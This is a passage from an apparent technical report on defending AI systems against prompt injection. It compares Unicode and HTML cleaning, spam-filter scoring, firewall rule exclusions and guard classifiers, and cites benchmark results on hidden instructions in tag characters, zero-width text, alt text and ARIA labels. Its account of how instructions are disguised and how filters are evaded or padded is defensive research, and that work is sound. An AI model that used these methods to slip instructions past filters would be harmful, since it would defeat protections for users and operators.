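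The decoder has to recognize every reference that the receiving program recognizes. dmsnell reported in *HTML API* that PHP's standard decoder did not recognize 720 of HTML's named references. Decoding too often also causes damage. An author who wants readers to see the code `&#39;` writes `&amp;#39;` in HTML. Until 2025, a WordPress filter converted this to `&#039;`, which a browser displays as an apostrophe, so a tutorial about character references would lose its example. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice, for security reasons. A filter can still decode a separate copy several times to look for disguised text.

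Steps 1 and 4 overlap in HTML. If the filter decodes `&lt;` to an angle bracket before it parses the page, the parser may treat quoted code as a tag and delete it. The filter should leave references to angle brackets and ampersands for the parser, which decodes them after it has found the real tags. NFKC can cause the same error because it turns fullwidth angle brackets into ordinary ones, so it is safer to parse the text in NFC form and then apply NFKC to the pieces of text the parser extracts.

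Steps 2 and 3 may need a second pass. An invisible character between an e and its accent stops NFC from combining them. After the filter removes that character, the "é" in "café" is still an e followed by a separate accent, so a search for the usual form of the word fails until the filter normalizes again.

Step 3 also destroys evidence. Stray tag characters are a warning sign, so the filter should record them before it removes them.

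### Matching on a copy

Saint-Andre notes that such changes are rarely reversible. Once software has turned "StPeter" into "stpeter", it can't tell which letters were capitals. SEI says NFKC is frequently the most suitable form for checking arbitrary text. A filter can apply NFKC to a copy, as with skeletons, and leave the original unchanged. Web firewalls also match against transformed copies.

The split also creates a risk, because the filter approves one text and the model reads another. UTR 36 describes the same problem with usernames. If the user registry treats two names as different but the access control system treats them as equal, a new user can access someone else's files.

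In an AI system, the most serious case is a sentence written in tag characters. The filter deletes the sentence from the copy, finds nothing wrong with the rest and then gives the model the original, which still contains the hidden sentence. A filter that works on a copy should therefore also delete or replace invisible characters in the original, or send the message to a stricter check. It can keep a character where a context rule allows it, as condition A1 does for a non-joiner between two Persian letters.

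The filter should run its rules on both the original and the cleaned copy, because cleaning can destroy patterns as well as reveal them. If it also maps positions in the copy to positions in the original, it can act on a single word and leave the rest of the message alone.

### A test of cleaning on retrieved documents

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured both the protection and the drawbacks of cleaning in retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Their benchmark has 6,200 pages in the style of social media, about half with visible instructions and half with hidden ones. Each page has a counterpart for comparison.

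They tested three defences on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. HTML cleaning removed or neutralized hidden elements and risky attributes. Unicode cleaning applied NFKC and stripped zero-width characters. The third defence required the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer. The table shows how often the model followed an injected instruction:

| Where the instruction was | No defence | HTML cleaning | Unicode cleaning | All three defences |
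|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Text with zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each kind of cleaning worked mainly on the disguises it was designed for, and neither had much effect on ARIA labels. The last column also includes the citation rule, so the reduction can't be attributed to cleaning alone. The better of the two cleaning results in each row averages about 10 percent, which is a rough estimate of what the two would achieve together.

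On 2,350 pages from real blogs, documentation and forums, all three defences reduced the attack success rate from 22.7 to 4.3 percent. Against attacks adapted to the defences, the rate fell from 28.9 to 5.4 percent. Almost half of the remaining failures in the main test involved visible instructions, which cleaning is meant to preserve. Another 31 percent involved look-alike or zero-width characters in code, where cleaning sometimes left them in place.

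The two cleaning steps reduced the share of questions that the system could answer by 1.8 to 2.2 percentage points. They also made search results slightly worse, lowering the mean reciprocal rank from 0.462 to 0.450. This measure is 1 if the first relevant document always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. HTML cleaning added only 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and Unicode cleaning added 5.

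The loss that Guo and Wei call negligible affects every question, while cleaning helps only when a retrieved page contains an attack. If that happens for one question in 10,000, and cleaning lowers the attack success rate from 25 to 10 percent, it prevents one successful attack in about 67,000 questions and loses roughly 1,300 answers. That may be worthwhile if the assistant can send money, but may not be if it only recommends restaurants.

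Some users may also lose more than the average. The benchmark includes harmless pages that contain commands, but Guo and Wei give no separate error rate for them and don't break down the lost answers by language or content. A question about a picture may depend on its alt text, and a search for a Persian word may fail if the cleaning removes the non-joiner from the documents but not from the query.

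## How spam filters weigh suspicious characters

Email filters have dealt with disguised text since the early 2000s. Many of them weigh an odd character along with everything else in the message, rather than cleaning or rejecting the message because of that character alone.

The earliest filters looked for words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe". MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) explains that honest emails sometimes contained the same words, and that spammers began to write "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe". Other spammers put spaces between the letters of a word, or split it with an HTML comment. Spammers later used look-alike letters. An advertisement in LevelBlue's *stupid spammer tricks multi character set text* has a Cherokee letter in place of an A, and Cyrillic letters in several other words.

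Some spammers encoded the whole text in base64. On a forum hosted by the software company HCL, a mail administrator reported many spam messages encoded this way but not one honest email, and saw no need for it in English text. Other spammers sent faulty base64. The Apache SpamAssassin bug report *illegal caracteres in base64 false the decoding*, closed in 2004, describes a message that two popular mail programs displayed without trouble. SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, could not decode all of it, so some of its tests missed the text.

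### Scoring one word at a time

In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) proposed scoring every word by how often it had appeared in spam. He had first spent about six months writing rules by hand. A search for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of spam and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of honest mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more honest mail.

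The new filter started from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 honest ones. It counted every word in them, including pieces of HTML and of the email headers, and gave each word w a spam probability:

p(w) = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Here b is the number of times the word occurs in spam, B is the number of spam messages, and g and G are the same counts for honest mail. Graham doubled g to reduce false positives. The filter caps b/B and 2g/G at 1 and keeps p between 0.01 and 0.99. It gives new words a p of 0.4.

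When a new email arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = ∏p / (∏p + ∏(1 − p))

If P is above 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, the email goes to spam. The filter starts at even odds of spam, and each word multiplies them by p/(1 − p). A word with a probability of 0.99 multiplies the odds by 99, and a word with 0.01 divides them by 99.

In one of Graham's examples, an honest email about programming contained "color", which scored 0.92 because spammers liked coloured text, and "California", which scored 0.84. Together they multiply the odds of spam by about 61. But "describe", "continuation" and "continuations" each scored 0.01, and together they divide the odds by about 970,000. The other ten words also lowered the odds, so the two suspicious words did not change the result.

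The other example is a spam message that mixed words suggesting spam with words suggesting honest mail, such as "shortest" and "sorry". It scored 0.9027, just over the cut-off, and was caught only because it contained "madam", a word that had never appeared in Graham's honest mail and scored 0.99. Without "madam", the other fourteen words give a probability of only 0.09. The filter would have used the next most telling word instead, but that could have raised the result to 0.30 at most.

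The formula treats words as independent evidence, which they aren't. In Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), a filter that had begun to distinguish capitals from small letters marked an honest email from Egypt as spam because it was entirely in capitals. Each capitalized word counted as separate evidence of spam, although the capitals were a single fact about the email. A filter for AI inputs could make the same mistake by counting every soft hyphen separately on a web page that has one in each long word.

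### Why a disguise can give a message away

A year after the first article, Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that spammers' attempts to conceal words had made their messages easier to catch. "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848, and "V1agra" had 0.9998. The plain word therefore multiplied the odds of spam by 65 and the disguised one by about 5,000. The disguised spelling is stronger evidence because hardly anyone writes it by accident, whereas honest people sometimes write "Viagra".

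The gap would be smaller for most people, because much of Graham's own mail was about spam and often mentioned the drug. The higher figure, 0.9998, isn't a precise measurement, because the rules Graham had described that January gave that fixed score to any word that had appeared only in spam and no more than ten times.

Splitting words had the same weakness. The letter S alone in a subject line scored 0.9427. *Plan for Spam FAQ* explains that Graham's filter ignored HTML comments, which rejoined words split by comments, but let meaningless HTML tags split words because the fragments soon acquired high scores. Fragments are less reliable evidence when they are also ordinary words, such as the "fun" in "funding". A filter could delete an invisible character that splits a word, score the whole word, and count the deletion as separate evidence. Graham suggested counting other features of a message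 as "virtual words" in this way.

Apache SpamAssassin's *Some Tips on Avoiding False Positives, For Senders* advises honest senders not to space out letters or put punctuation inside words, because these techniques are far more common in spam. Microsoft reached a similar conclusion about the tag characters in the 2026 loan emails.

A disguise helps the defender only if it is rarer in honest mail than in spam, and that depends on whose mail the filter has learned from. Suppose a filter counts the zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ) as a word of its own, and has found 40 of them in 4,000 spam messages. Graham's formula gives these results for two recipients with 4,000 honest emails each:

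| Recipient | ZWNJs in honest mail | Spam probability | Effect on the odds of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads mostly English | 2 | 0.91 | Multiplied by 10 |
| Reads mostly Persian | 6,000 | 0.01 | Divided by 99 |

If an email provider trained one filter on mostly English mail and used it for everyone, the Persian reader's mail would get the first score. Partly for this reason, Graham wanted each user to have separate probabilities. The method also relies on spaces to separate words, so it would need another way to split Chinese or Japanese text.

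Graham's later filter scored the same word differently depending on where it appeared. The word "free" had a spam probability of 0.98 in a subject line and 0.65 in the body of an email. The filter learned this difference from examples, and an AI input filter could likewise learn that base64 is ordinary in an attachment but unusual in a sentence.

### SpamAssassin's points

SpamAssassin gives a message points for each rule it matches and, by default, treats the message as spam if its total reaches 5. Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file* lists the points for each rule. The developers ran most of the rules on collections of sorted mail, and a simple learning program chose scores that would wrongly flag about one honest message in 2,500.

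Each rule can have four scores, depending on whether SpamAssassin's own Bayesian filter is on and whether the software may look up senders and links online. With both on, the rules for disguised text include these:

| Rule | What it looks for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| `MIME_BASE64_TEXT` | Plain text that didn't need base64 | 1.741 |
| `NULL_IN_BODY` | NUL characters | 1.596 |
| `BASE64_LENGTH_79_INF` | Base64 lines longer than email normally allows | 1.502 |
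| `FUZZY_PHARMACY` | Disguised spellings of "pharmacy" | 1.353 |
| `OBFUSCATING_COMMENT` | HTML comments that break up text | 0.723 |
| `HTML_FONT_LOW_CONTRAST` | Text close to its background colour | 0.001 |
| `FROM_EXCESS_BASE64` | Unneeded base64 in the sender's name | 0.001 |

No single rule in the table gives enough points to mark a message as spam, and even the top three together give only 4.839. The Bayesian filter doesn't give enough alone either. It adds 3.5 points when it rates a message as almost certainly spam, with another 0.2 in the most extreme cases, and subtracts 1.9 when the message looks clearly honest. An honest newsletter that a program has needlessly encoded in base64 would therefore score 1.741 − 1.9, slightly below zero. A message with the same encoding that the filter rates as almost certainly spam would score 1.741 + 3.5 = 5.241, which passes the spam threshold only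 because of the base64 points.

Graham objected to scoring spam with points because nobody knows what a point means, whereas a probability has a definite meaning. But multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the point and probability methods both add up evidence, and both can count the same fact more than once.

### Base64 and mail in other languages

Apache's *SpamAssassin rules file* describes `MIME_BASE64_TEXT` as a test for text "disguised using base64 encoding". According to a SpamAssassin bug report about Traditional Chinese Windows, Microsoft's Outlook encoded ordinary Chinese email this way with its standard settings, so each message matched the rule even when the sender had no intention of disguising anything. In January 2007, the developers exempted Big5, the character set those emails used.

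Some administrators adjusted the scores themselves. In a reply to Tiredhead's *Can I lower SpamAssassin points for CHARSET_FARAWAY_HEADER?* (2007), one who received a lot of mail from Korea reported cutting the rule's score from 1.885 to 1.3.

The code in Apache SpamAssassin's *MIMEEval* has a narrower rule. It matches only if:

- a part of the email contains text in base64;
- its label names no character set, or names ASCII, which email can carry without any encoding;
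- the sender's software hasn't marked the part as an attachment or for display inline.

Chinese and Russian emails normally specify another character set, so they pass. The rule still adds only 0.001 points to the spam score unless both the Bayesian filter and the online checks are on.

A related rule covered Western European text. old_brunsand1's *Spamassasin MIME_BASE64_LATIN* describes the rule penalizing messages from a website's contact form because the site's software encoded every email in base64, even when the text didn't need it. SpamAssassin's developers later disabled the rule, noting that it no longer matched anything.

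Rspamd, another spam filter, checks the text instead of its label. The rule in *Add MIME_BASE64_TEXT_BOGUS rule* gives one point to base64 text that contains only ASCII characters. This works even when a sender's software mislabels the text, but the contact form's English messages would still get the point.

Other SpamAssassin rules accidentally penalized mail in certain languages. In Apache SpamAssassin's *FPs on DOS_HIGHBIT_HDRS_BODY* (2010), a user sent a test email with a Chinese name in the From line and "This is a test" in Chinese as the text. It matched a rule worth 3.8 points, so one more modest match could have sent it to spam. The developers also had to exempt Japanese mail from a rule about the ratio of spaces to other characters.

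In an Apache SpamAssassin bug report about excessive scores, a valid email from a Japanese physics laboratory got 6.1 points because it lacked an optional space between the sender's name and address. Several rules each penalized the missing space, and their combined score exceeded the spam threshold.

Some rules avoid this problem by using the recipient's language settings. SpamAssassin can give 3.2 points to a message in a foreign character set, but only if the user has listed which languages to expect. It also checks that at least half of the characters in the body are outside ASCII, because a Russian character set can also encode plain English.

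Apache SpamAssassin's developers also have to keep revising its scores. In 2019 they cut a rule about hexadecimal strings in links from as much as 2.8 points to 0.1, commenting that it was "performing terribly". In 2021, after reports of false positives, they removed the fixed scores from two rules for recognizing bulk mailing software and put the rules up for re-evaluation. They had little or no sorted mail for testing those two rules. The change log for summer 2025 still has several entries for avoiding false positives.

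### Invisible characters in spam rules

Rspamd keeps a list of zero-width characters to look for in messages. *Fix emoji joiner FP* (Stakhov, 2022) removed the zero-width joiner from the list after a false positive involving emoji. The zero-width non-joiner stayed, with a comment that it might have a use in ligatures and should possibly be removed too. The comment doesn't mention Persian, which uses the character in ordinary spelling.

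Stakhov's list also has U+0FEF, a code point with no character, presumably as a typo for U+FEFF, an invisible character that belongs only at the start of a text. Spammers have put U+FEFF inside links, which the security company LevelBlue called "trivially easy to detect", but a list that has U+0FEF instead would miss it.

Newer rules also require other evidence. The rule in Sublime Security's *Callback phishing* (2026) matches a message only if it has many invisible characters, comes from a free email provider and contains a phone number. Another, in the company's *Body* (2026), looks for clusters of invisible characters together with wording about student loans. Its character list includes both joiners and several bidi controls, but an ordinary Persian or Arabic email would pass because it lacks the loan wording. These rules are so specific that an operator needs a new one for each kind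 of scam.

### Padding a message with innocent words

If a filter adds up evidence, a spammer can add innocent text to outweigh the suspicious parts. Suppose a message has three words that score 0.99 and thirty invented words, which Graham's filter would score at 0.4 each. If the filter counted every word, the invented ones would reduce the odds of spam from about 970,000 to 1 to about 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83, and the message would get through. The filter actually uses only fifteen words, so at most twelve of the invented ones count and the probability stays above 0.999.

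Graham thought an earlier filter by Pantel and Lin, which used every word, would be easy to defeat with a block of random text. By August 2003, spammers were adding dictionary words and passages from books and news articles. Neither worked well against Graham's filter, because most of the added words were neutral and couldn't displace the incriminating ones.

Words typical of the recipient's own mail are more effective at getting spam past the filter. One spam message got through because it happened to mention three programming languages and "Morris", the name of a friend of Graham's. All four words scored 0.01. Graham argued that spammers couldn't know such words for each recipient. His argument is less convincing when the target is a public figure or a company, because an attacker can find the target's vocabulary online.

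Graham proposed several countermeasures in case spammers got better at padding. A filter could score pairs of words, check whether the suspicious words occur close together, score the HTML separately, test whether the added text is grammatical, or follow the links and examine the website. The evidence that padding failed comes mostly from one programmer's mailbox, when spammers had been attacking such filters for only a few months. Graham warned that padding might work later.

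### What carries over to AI inputs

The main lesson is that an input filter should be trained on the kind of mail or documents it will receive, in the languages their authors use. This is harder for prompt injection than for spam. Users of Graham's filter trained it by deleting spam with a special button, but people won't report a hidden instruction they can't see.

Attacks are also much rarer than spam. At the base rate Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, SpamAssassin's target of one false positive in 2,500 honest messages would produce about 1,300 false alarms for each hidden attack. Graham's formula has a similar problem because it assumes spam and honest mail are equally common. If only one message in 10,000 were hostile, the evidence that gave the "madam" email a probability of 0.90 would give it a probability of about 0.0009.

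Graham considered losing a legitimate email about ten times as bad as receiving spam. In one month the filter missed four of about 1,750 spam messages, which wasted a few seconds of Graham's time. Four missed injections could do much more harm if the assistant can make payments. By Graham's estimate, at most 15 in a million people respond to spam, so spammers need to reach huge numbers of people, but an attacker who targets one company's assistant may need only one success.

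Such an attacker is also harder to detect by vocabulary, because an instruction to forward a file can use the same words as an honest office email, while a spam message usually needs a sales pitch with recognizable words. If everyone uses the same filter, the attacker can also test messages on a copy. In 2003 Graham already knew of a company that would check customers' emails against SpamAssassin before the customers sent them.

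Points therefore suit tokens that honest writers often use, such as base64 or a stray soft hyphen. A whole sentence in tag characters has almost no honest use outside security research and testing, so a filter should send any message containing one to a stricter check, however innocent the rest looks. The filter should also score each passage separately, so that a long honest document can't outweigh one hostile paragraph. Scoring passages separately will probably cause more false positives, as it did for the perplexity filter that scored short stretches of each prompt.

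## How web application firewalls handle legitimate exceptions

A web application firewall inspects each request to a website before the site's software receives it. A request contains an address, technical headers, cookies and often the contents of a form. Many of these firewalls work much like spam filters, adding points for each rule a request matches. Unlike the body of an email, a form divides its text into named fields, so an operator can relax a rule for one field and keep it for the others.

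Many firewalls use the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of rules that run on an engine such as ModSecurity or Coraza. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023) reports that Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare have adopted it in their firewalls.

### Why honest requests look like attacks

Most websites store their data in a database that accepts commands in a language called SQL. Poorly written software builds a command by putting a visitor's text between two apostrophes. For a customer called O'Brien, the command would contain `surname = 'O'Brien'`, and the database would read the name as ending after the O. Attackers can exploit the same mistake to add text that the database runs as a command, which is known as SQL injection. Well-written software sends the command and the surname separately, which makes the apostrophe harmless. A firewall's general rules have to work in front of both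 kinds of software.

Angle brackets cause similar trouble, because bloggers use them for headings and attackers use them to insert scripts. Many SQL keywords, such as "select", "where", "having" and "or", are also ordinary English words.

In *quantitative*, a bug report for a CRS testing tool, RedXanadu (2024) measured how often one SQL rule from the default set matched ordinary sentences. The rule uses a library that labels each word by its possible role in SQL, then looks for sequences typical of attacks. It flagged 31 of 100,000 sentences from English news. In a smaller test, it flagged "People having immunotherapy or other continuing antibody treatments for cancer", which contains the SQL keywords "having" and "or".

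Of the 31 sentences, 27 contained a quotation mark or an apostrophe. Some of these matches may come from normalization. In the smaller test, ModSecurity flagged four sentences and Coraza flagged one. The three that Coraza let through had curly quotation marks, which appear as straight ones in ModSecurity's log. RedXanadu mentions another possible cause, that Coraza uses a different version of the library. Either way, a developer who measured false positives only with Coraza would underestimate them for ModSecurity users.

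### One search, step by step

netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* is a tutorial for firewall operators. Its author set up a website with the publishing software Drupal, posted articles about SQL injection, and searched them for SQL statements with all the CRS rules switched on. The firewall handles such a search in four steps:

1. It splits the request into parts and finds the search words in a field called `keys`.
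2. It prepares a transformed copy of the text for the rules. In an example from OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning*, `<h1>Welcome+To+My+Blog</h1>` becomes `<h1>welcome to my blog</h1>`.
3. It compares the copy with each rule. A match adds 5, 4, 3 or 2 points, depending on the severity of the suspected attack.
4. It adds up the points and blocks the request if the total reaches the threshold, normally 5.

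One group of searches scored 78 points each:

| Reason for the alerts | Alerts | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL rules in the default set | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| SQL rules from the next stricter set | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| A repeated field name and forbidden characters | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Too many special characters | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 16 | | 78 |

The default rules alone would have blocked the search, since they gave it five times the points needed for a block. Five of the six SQL rules matched twice, probably because Drupal sent the search words twice. One harmless oddity also counted several times in the email from the Japanese physics laboratory.

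None of the SpamAssassin rules for disguised text could mark a message as spam on its own, but a single critical match in CRS reaches the blocking threshold. A higher threshold would let more legitimate requests through. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* advises against raising it, because some kinds of attack match only one rule and so would never score more than 5. Cloudflare nevertheless sets its default threshold at 40 and its strictest at 25, and warns that file uploads may reach 25.

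### What stricter levels cost

CRS sorts its rules into four "paranoia levels". Each level adds rules to those of the levels below. According to OWASP, the developers introduced them for version 3.0 in 2016, when they were also removing rules from the default set to reduce false positives. A family of rules that count special characters, such as brackets and semicolons, becomes stricter at each level:

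| Level | Intended for | False positives to expect | Special characters that trigger an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any website | Hardly any | No limit |
| 2 | A shop with customers' data | Some | 12 |
| 3 | Online banking | Many | 6 |
| 4 | An organization's most valuable systems | A large number | 2 |

Other rules restrict which characters may appear. In an old version of CRS that LevelBlue reproduces, the default rule forbade only the NUL character, so that it would work for sites in languages other than English. The strict version accepted only printable ASCII in form fields, which excludes "café" and all Russian text. F5 lists four levels of strictness in the current rules, from forbidding NUL to forbidding everything outside a "very strict set".

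At level 4, netnea's 10,000 harmless requests produced more than 28,000 alerts, and 4,986 of the requests scored at least 5. Most of those requests were unrelated to the articles about SQL. In 3,532 requests, the only alert came from a level 2 rule that looks for hexadecimal numbers, which random session cookies happened to resemble. The author designed this traffic to cause false alarms, so the figures reflect a difficult site rather than a typical one.

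Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *ModSec-Learn*, compared the levels on 5,000 honest samples and 5,000 SQL injections. They tried every possible threshold and reported how many attacks each level caught when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest samples. They also replaced the fixed points with weights that a learning program had chosen:

| Level | SQL rules in use | Attacks caught with fixed points | Attacks caught with learned weights |
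|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 51 | 75.5% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 58 | 68.6% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 60 | 68.6% | 99.4% |

When each rule had a fixed number of points, adding rules gave worse results. The added rules matched so many honest samples that the threshold had to rise to keep false positives at 1 percent, and more attacks then fell below it. The learning program could give a noisy rule little weight, or a negative weight if the rule matched honest text more often than attacks. However, it had trained on samples from the same collection as the test samples, so its results might be worse on a new website. Learned weights made no difference at level 1.

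Level 1 misses attacks too. In *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), it missed 109 of 901 SQL injections from a commercial scanner.

The CRS developers say they prefer a false positive to a missed attack, but they don't accept every rule on that basis. *False Negatives, False Positives* (Michela, 2025) describes a user's report of SQL commands in the header that identifies the browser. Extending four rules to that header caught 82 percent of the requests at level 2, but also caused false positives. The commands looked like random text that would not work against any database, so the team left the rules unchanged. The team also moved many existing rules from level 1 to higher levels in version 4 (OWASP CRS, 2026).

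An operator can run the rules of a higher level without counting their points towards the threshold. The operator can then see in the log which legitimate requests the new rules would flag, and write exceptions before switching on blocking. Raising the threshold during the trial would be simpler but would let through attacks that the firewall already stops.

### Exceptions for one rule, one field and one address

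CRS calls an exception an "exclusion". It can be broad or narrow:

| The operator turns off | What remains in force |
|---|---|
| All SQL rules, everywhere | Only rules against other kinds of attack |
| One rule, everywhere | All the other rules |
| One rule, for one field | That rule too, for all other fields |
| One rule, for one field at one address | That rule too, for fields of the same name on other pages |

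Suppose members of a programming forum keep triggering the SQL rules. If the operator turns those rules off everywhere, the login form also loses their protection, even though nobody needs to write SQL there. Excluding only the text of forum posts keeps the login form protected. An operator can also apply rules to a single field. OWASP CRS's *Running CRS rules only on certain parameters* (2017) describes a site with a known weakness in its search field. The operator applies the SQL rules only to that field, so visitors can write about SQL everywhere else.

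A narrow exclusion still removes protection in the place it covers. The netnea tutorial describes a choice between blocking honest searches for SQL and letting SQL injections reach the search form. It turns off the SQL rules for the `keys` field on the search page, on the grounds that Drupal is mature enough to handle such text safely. Another exclusion covers password fields, because one user's password was `/bin/bash`, the name of a program that runs commands. Without that exclusion, the firewall would also write the password into its log at every login.

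False positives can be hard to tell from attacks. The netnea author once showed a workshop how to exclude a supposed false positive and learned that the example was a real attack.

Exclusions tend to stay in place. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules for finding attacks in computer logs. Developers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years, and they lasted just as long when no other rule covered the same kind of attack. Sigma is not a firewall, but its developers, like firewall operators, are under pressure to silence rules that raise too many false alarms and have little reason to revisit the exclusions later.

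Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also examined who could exploit the exclusions. Of those based on a file's path, 64.1 percent would apply to any program with the right file name, which an attacker can choose without special privileges. Exploiting most of the rest required write access to a protected folder. An AI input filter that exempted documents titled "Security report" would have the same weakness as the file-name exclusions. An exemption for documents from a signed-in security team would be harder to exploit.

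### Declaring what a field may contain

Under the positive security model, each field has its own allowlist. For example, a page number may contain only digits. Somebody has to describe every field and update the descriptions when developers change a form.

Some firewalls learn descriptions of legitimate input from traffic. Commercial products need a minimum number of examples first. *WAPP* (2026) reports that Imperva's requires 50 different senders over at least 12 hours, and FortiWeb's 400 observations. The paper also presents a system that learns such rules and tests it on three small websites.

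The learned rules worked well on fields with a simple format. Five attacks had passed CRS at level 1 with the recommended threshold. The researchers tried each one in a page number field and in a search field limited to letters, digits and spaces. The learned rules blocked all ten requests and accepted a search for "apple juice". They would presumably also have blocked a search for "O'Brien" because it contains an apostrophe.

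Free text was much harder for WAPP. By default, it allows a special character only if the character appears in at least 90 percent of a field's values. On one site, full stops appeared in 73 percent of honest comments, commas in 47 percent and apostrophes in 27 percent, so the rule forbade all three and blocked comments such as "Great product, arrived on time!" In a wider test on the two other sites, the learned rules blocked no honest values in fields with a fixed format, but blocked 33 to 47 percent in text fields.

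In one test of usernames, lowering the required frequency from 90 to 10 percent helped. The rule had blocked 28 of 43 honest names at 90 percent. At 10 percent it blocked none and still stopped all 13 attacks, although it accepted two harmless test strings that the stricter rule had blocked. But how often a character occurs is a poor measure of whether the people who use it need it. Even the 10 percent limit would exclude the apostrophe on a site where fewer than one surname in ten has one.

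Learning rules from live traffic also requires that the traffic contain few attacks. WAPP's researchers turned off the safeguards and added malicious requests to 990 honest ones in the training data. With about two malicious requests, the learned username rule accepted a sixth of the test attacks. With about five, it accepted half, and with about ten (1 percent of the data), it accepted all of them.

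The safeguards include ignoring requests that CRS has flagged and restoring the 90 percent requirement. With them on, the rule accepted no attacks even when 10 percent of the training data was malicious, but it blocked 12 of 15 honest usernames and every honest value in the comment field.

The researchers also gave the same clean data to a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, and asked it to write the rules. Its username rule blocked none of 50 honest names, while the statistical method's rule blocked 38. Its comment rule blocked 13 of 50 honest comments, compared with 39 for the statistical method, but accepted two of ten attacks. The researchers kept the statistical method and suggest that the model propose which characters a field should allow and a person approve them. They did not test how well the rules work as a website changes.

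### When the firewall and the application disagree

A rule for one field protects it only if the firewall and the application locate and interpret that field in the same way. A form that uploads a file sends its contents in separate parts, each of which can specify its own character encoding. In January 2026, OWASP CRS (2026) fixed a default rule that was supposed to check these encodings but checked only the last part. Before the fix, text in an earlier part could reach the application in an encoding that the other rules were not designed to read.

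Exceptions can create similar gaps. The firewall parses each request according to its declared content type, and CRS accepts only types that the firewall can parse safely. If an operator allows another type without enabling the right parser, an attacker may be able to bypass the firewall completely.

One defence is to rewrite each request into a single standard form before the firewall and the application process it. *WAFFLED* (2025) describes a program that does this with a strict parser based on the web's published standards. Such a parser may reject honest requests from software that follows the standards loosely.

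AI applications can apply the same defence to data with a fixed structure. If a request to a tool contains the same field twice, a filter might check the first value while the tool uses the second. The application can avoid this by parsing the request once, refusing repeated fields, and building a new request from the values it has checked.

### Fields in AI applications

Rules designed for forms can block harmless prompts. In *ModSecurity + CRS 4.19.0 blocking JSON POST*, a user reports that CRS blocked a field called `params.system` because its text began with "Make", which is an ordinary way to begin an instruction but also a command for building software. The user tried narrow exclusions and, as a last resort, turned off for that address the rule that compares the score with the threshold. The other rules can still add points, but their total no longer blocks anything there.

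A prompt or the body of an email is like a comment field, and WAPP's results suggest that a learned list of permitted characters would block much of it. But an AI application also handles data with a narrower format. An assistant that books meeting rooms could check these fields before it acts:

| Field | What the filter accepts | What an attacker could still put there |
|---|---|---|
| Date | A real date in one format | A wrong date |
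| Number of guests | A whole number from 1 to 100 | A wrong number |
| Room | A name from the company's list | The wrong room |
| File name | A short name in any script | A short instruction |
| Title | One line of limited length | A short instruction |
| Message | Running text, with context rules for invisible characters | Almost any instruction in plain words |

The first three rules prevent anyone from hiding a sentence in those fields. The rules for file names and titles are weaker because those fields contain natural language. They can exclude line breaks, markup and stray tag characters, but they have to allow the apostrophe in O'Brien and the zero-width non-joiner in a Persian title.

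Field rules also limit what a successful injection can do. If the assistant follows a hidden instruction in the message to book a room, it still can't put a private document in the date field. It could put one in the title field, so the operator might also restrict who can see the booking.

Exclusions are harder to justify for AI inputs than for websites. The netnea author could let SQL through to the search form because well-written software treats it as plain text. No comparable method makes a language model treat every instruction in an email as plain text. An operator who relaxes a rule for the message field therefore needs another reason to think it is safe, such as the assistant being able only to summarize the message, without access to private files or tools.

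## Learned classifiers and their errors on harmless text

An article about prompt injection may quote an attack word for word. Rules based on keywords, characters or fields can't tell the article from the attack. A guard model might be able to. This is a machine learning model that reads a text before the main model does and estimates how likely the text is to be an attack.

Many guard models are small classifiers. Developers collect texts, label each one harmless or hostile, and train the classifier to predict the labels. It then handles a new text in three steps:

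1. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens.
2. The classifier computes values for each token that also depend on the tokens around it, and combines them into a score from 0 to 1.
3. The filter blocks the text if the score is above a threshold, often 0.5.

The second step lets the word "ignore" count for more in an order to the model than in a question about a software warning. Some developers instead ask a general language model to judge the text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) gave two such judges a user's request and a tool's output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested.

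A classifier learns whatever separates attacks from harmless text in its training data. If "ignore" appears there mostly in attacks, the classifier may block an honest question just because it contains that word.

### The NotInject test

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, named this error over-defence and built a test for it. NotInject consists of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. To find the words, Li and Liu ranked the vocabulary of a set of attacks and a set of harmless prompts by frequency, then compared the ranks:

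Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

Candidate trigger words rank much higher among attacks than among harmless prompts, such as a word that ranks 50th in attacks and 3,000th in harmless prompts. GPT-4o-mini and then three people with security expertise removed unsuitable candidates. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 prompts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words, and people checked that they were harmless.

The table shows the percentage of texts that each model classified correctly:

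| Model | NotInject | Ordinary harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
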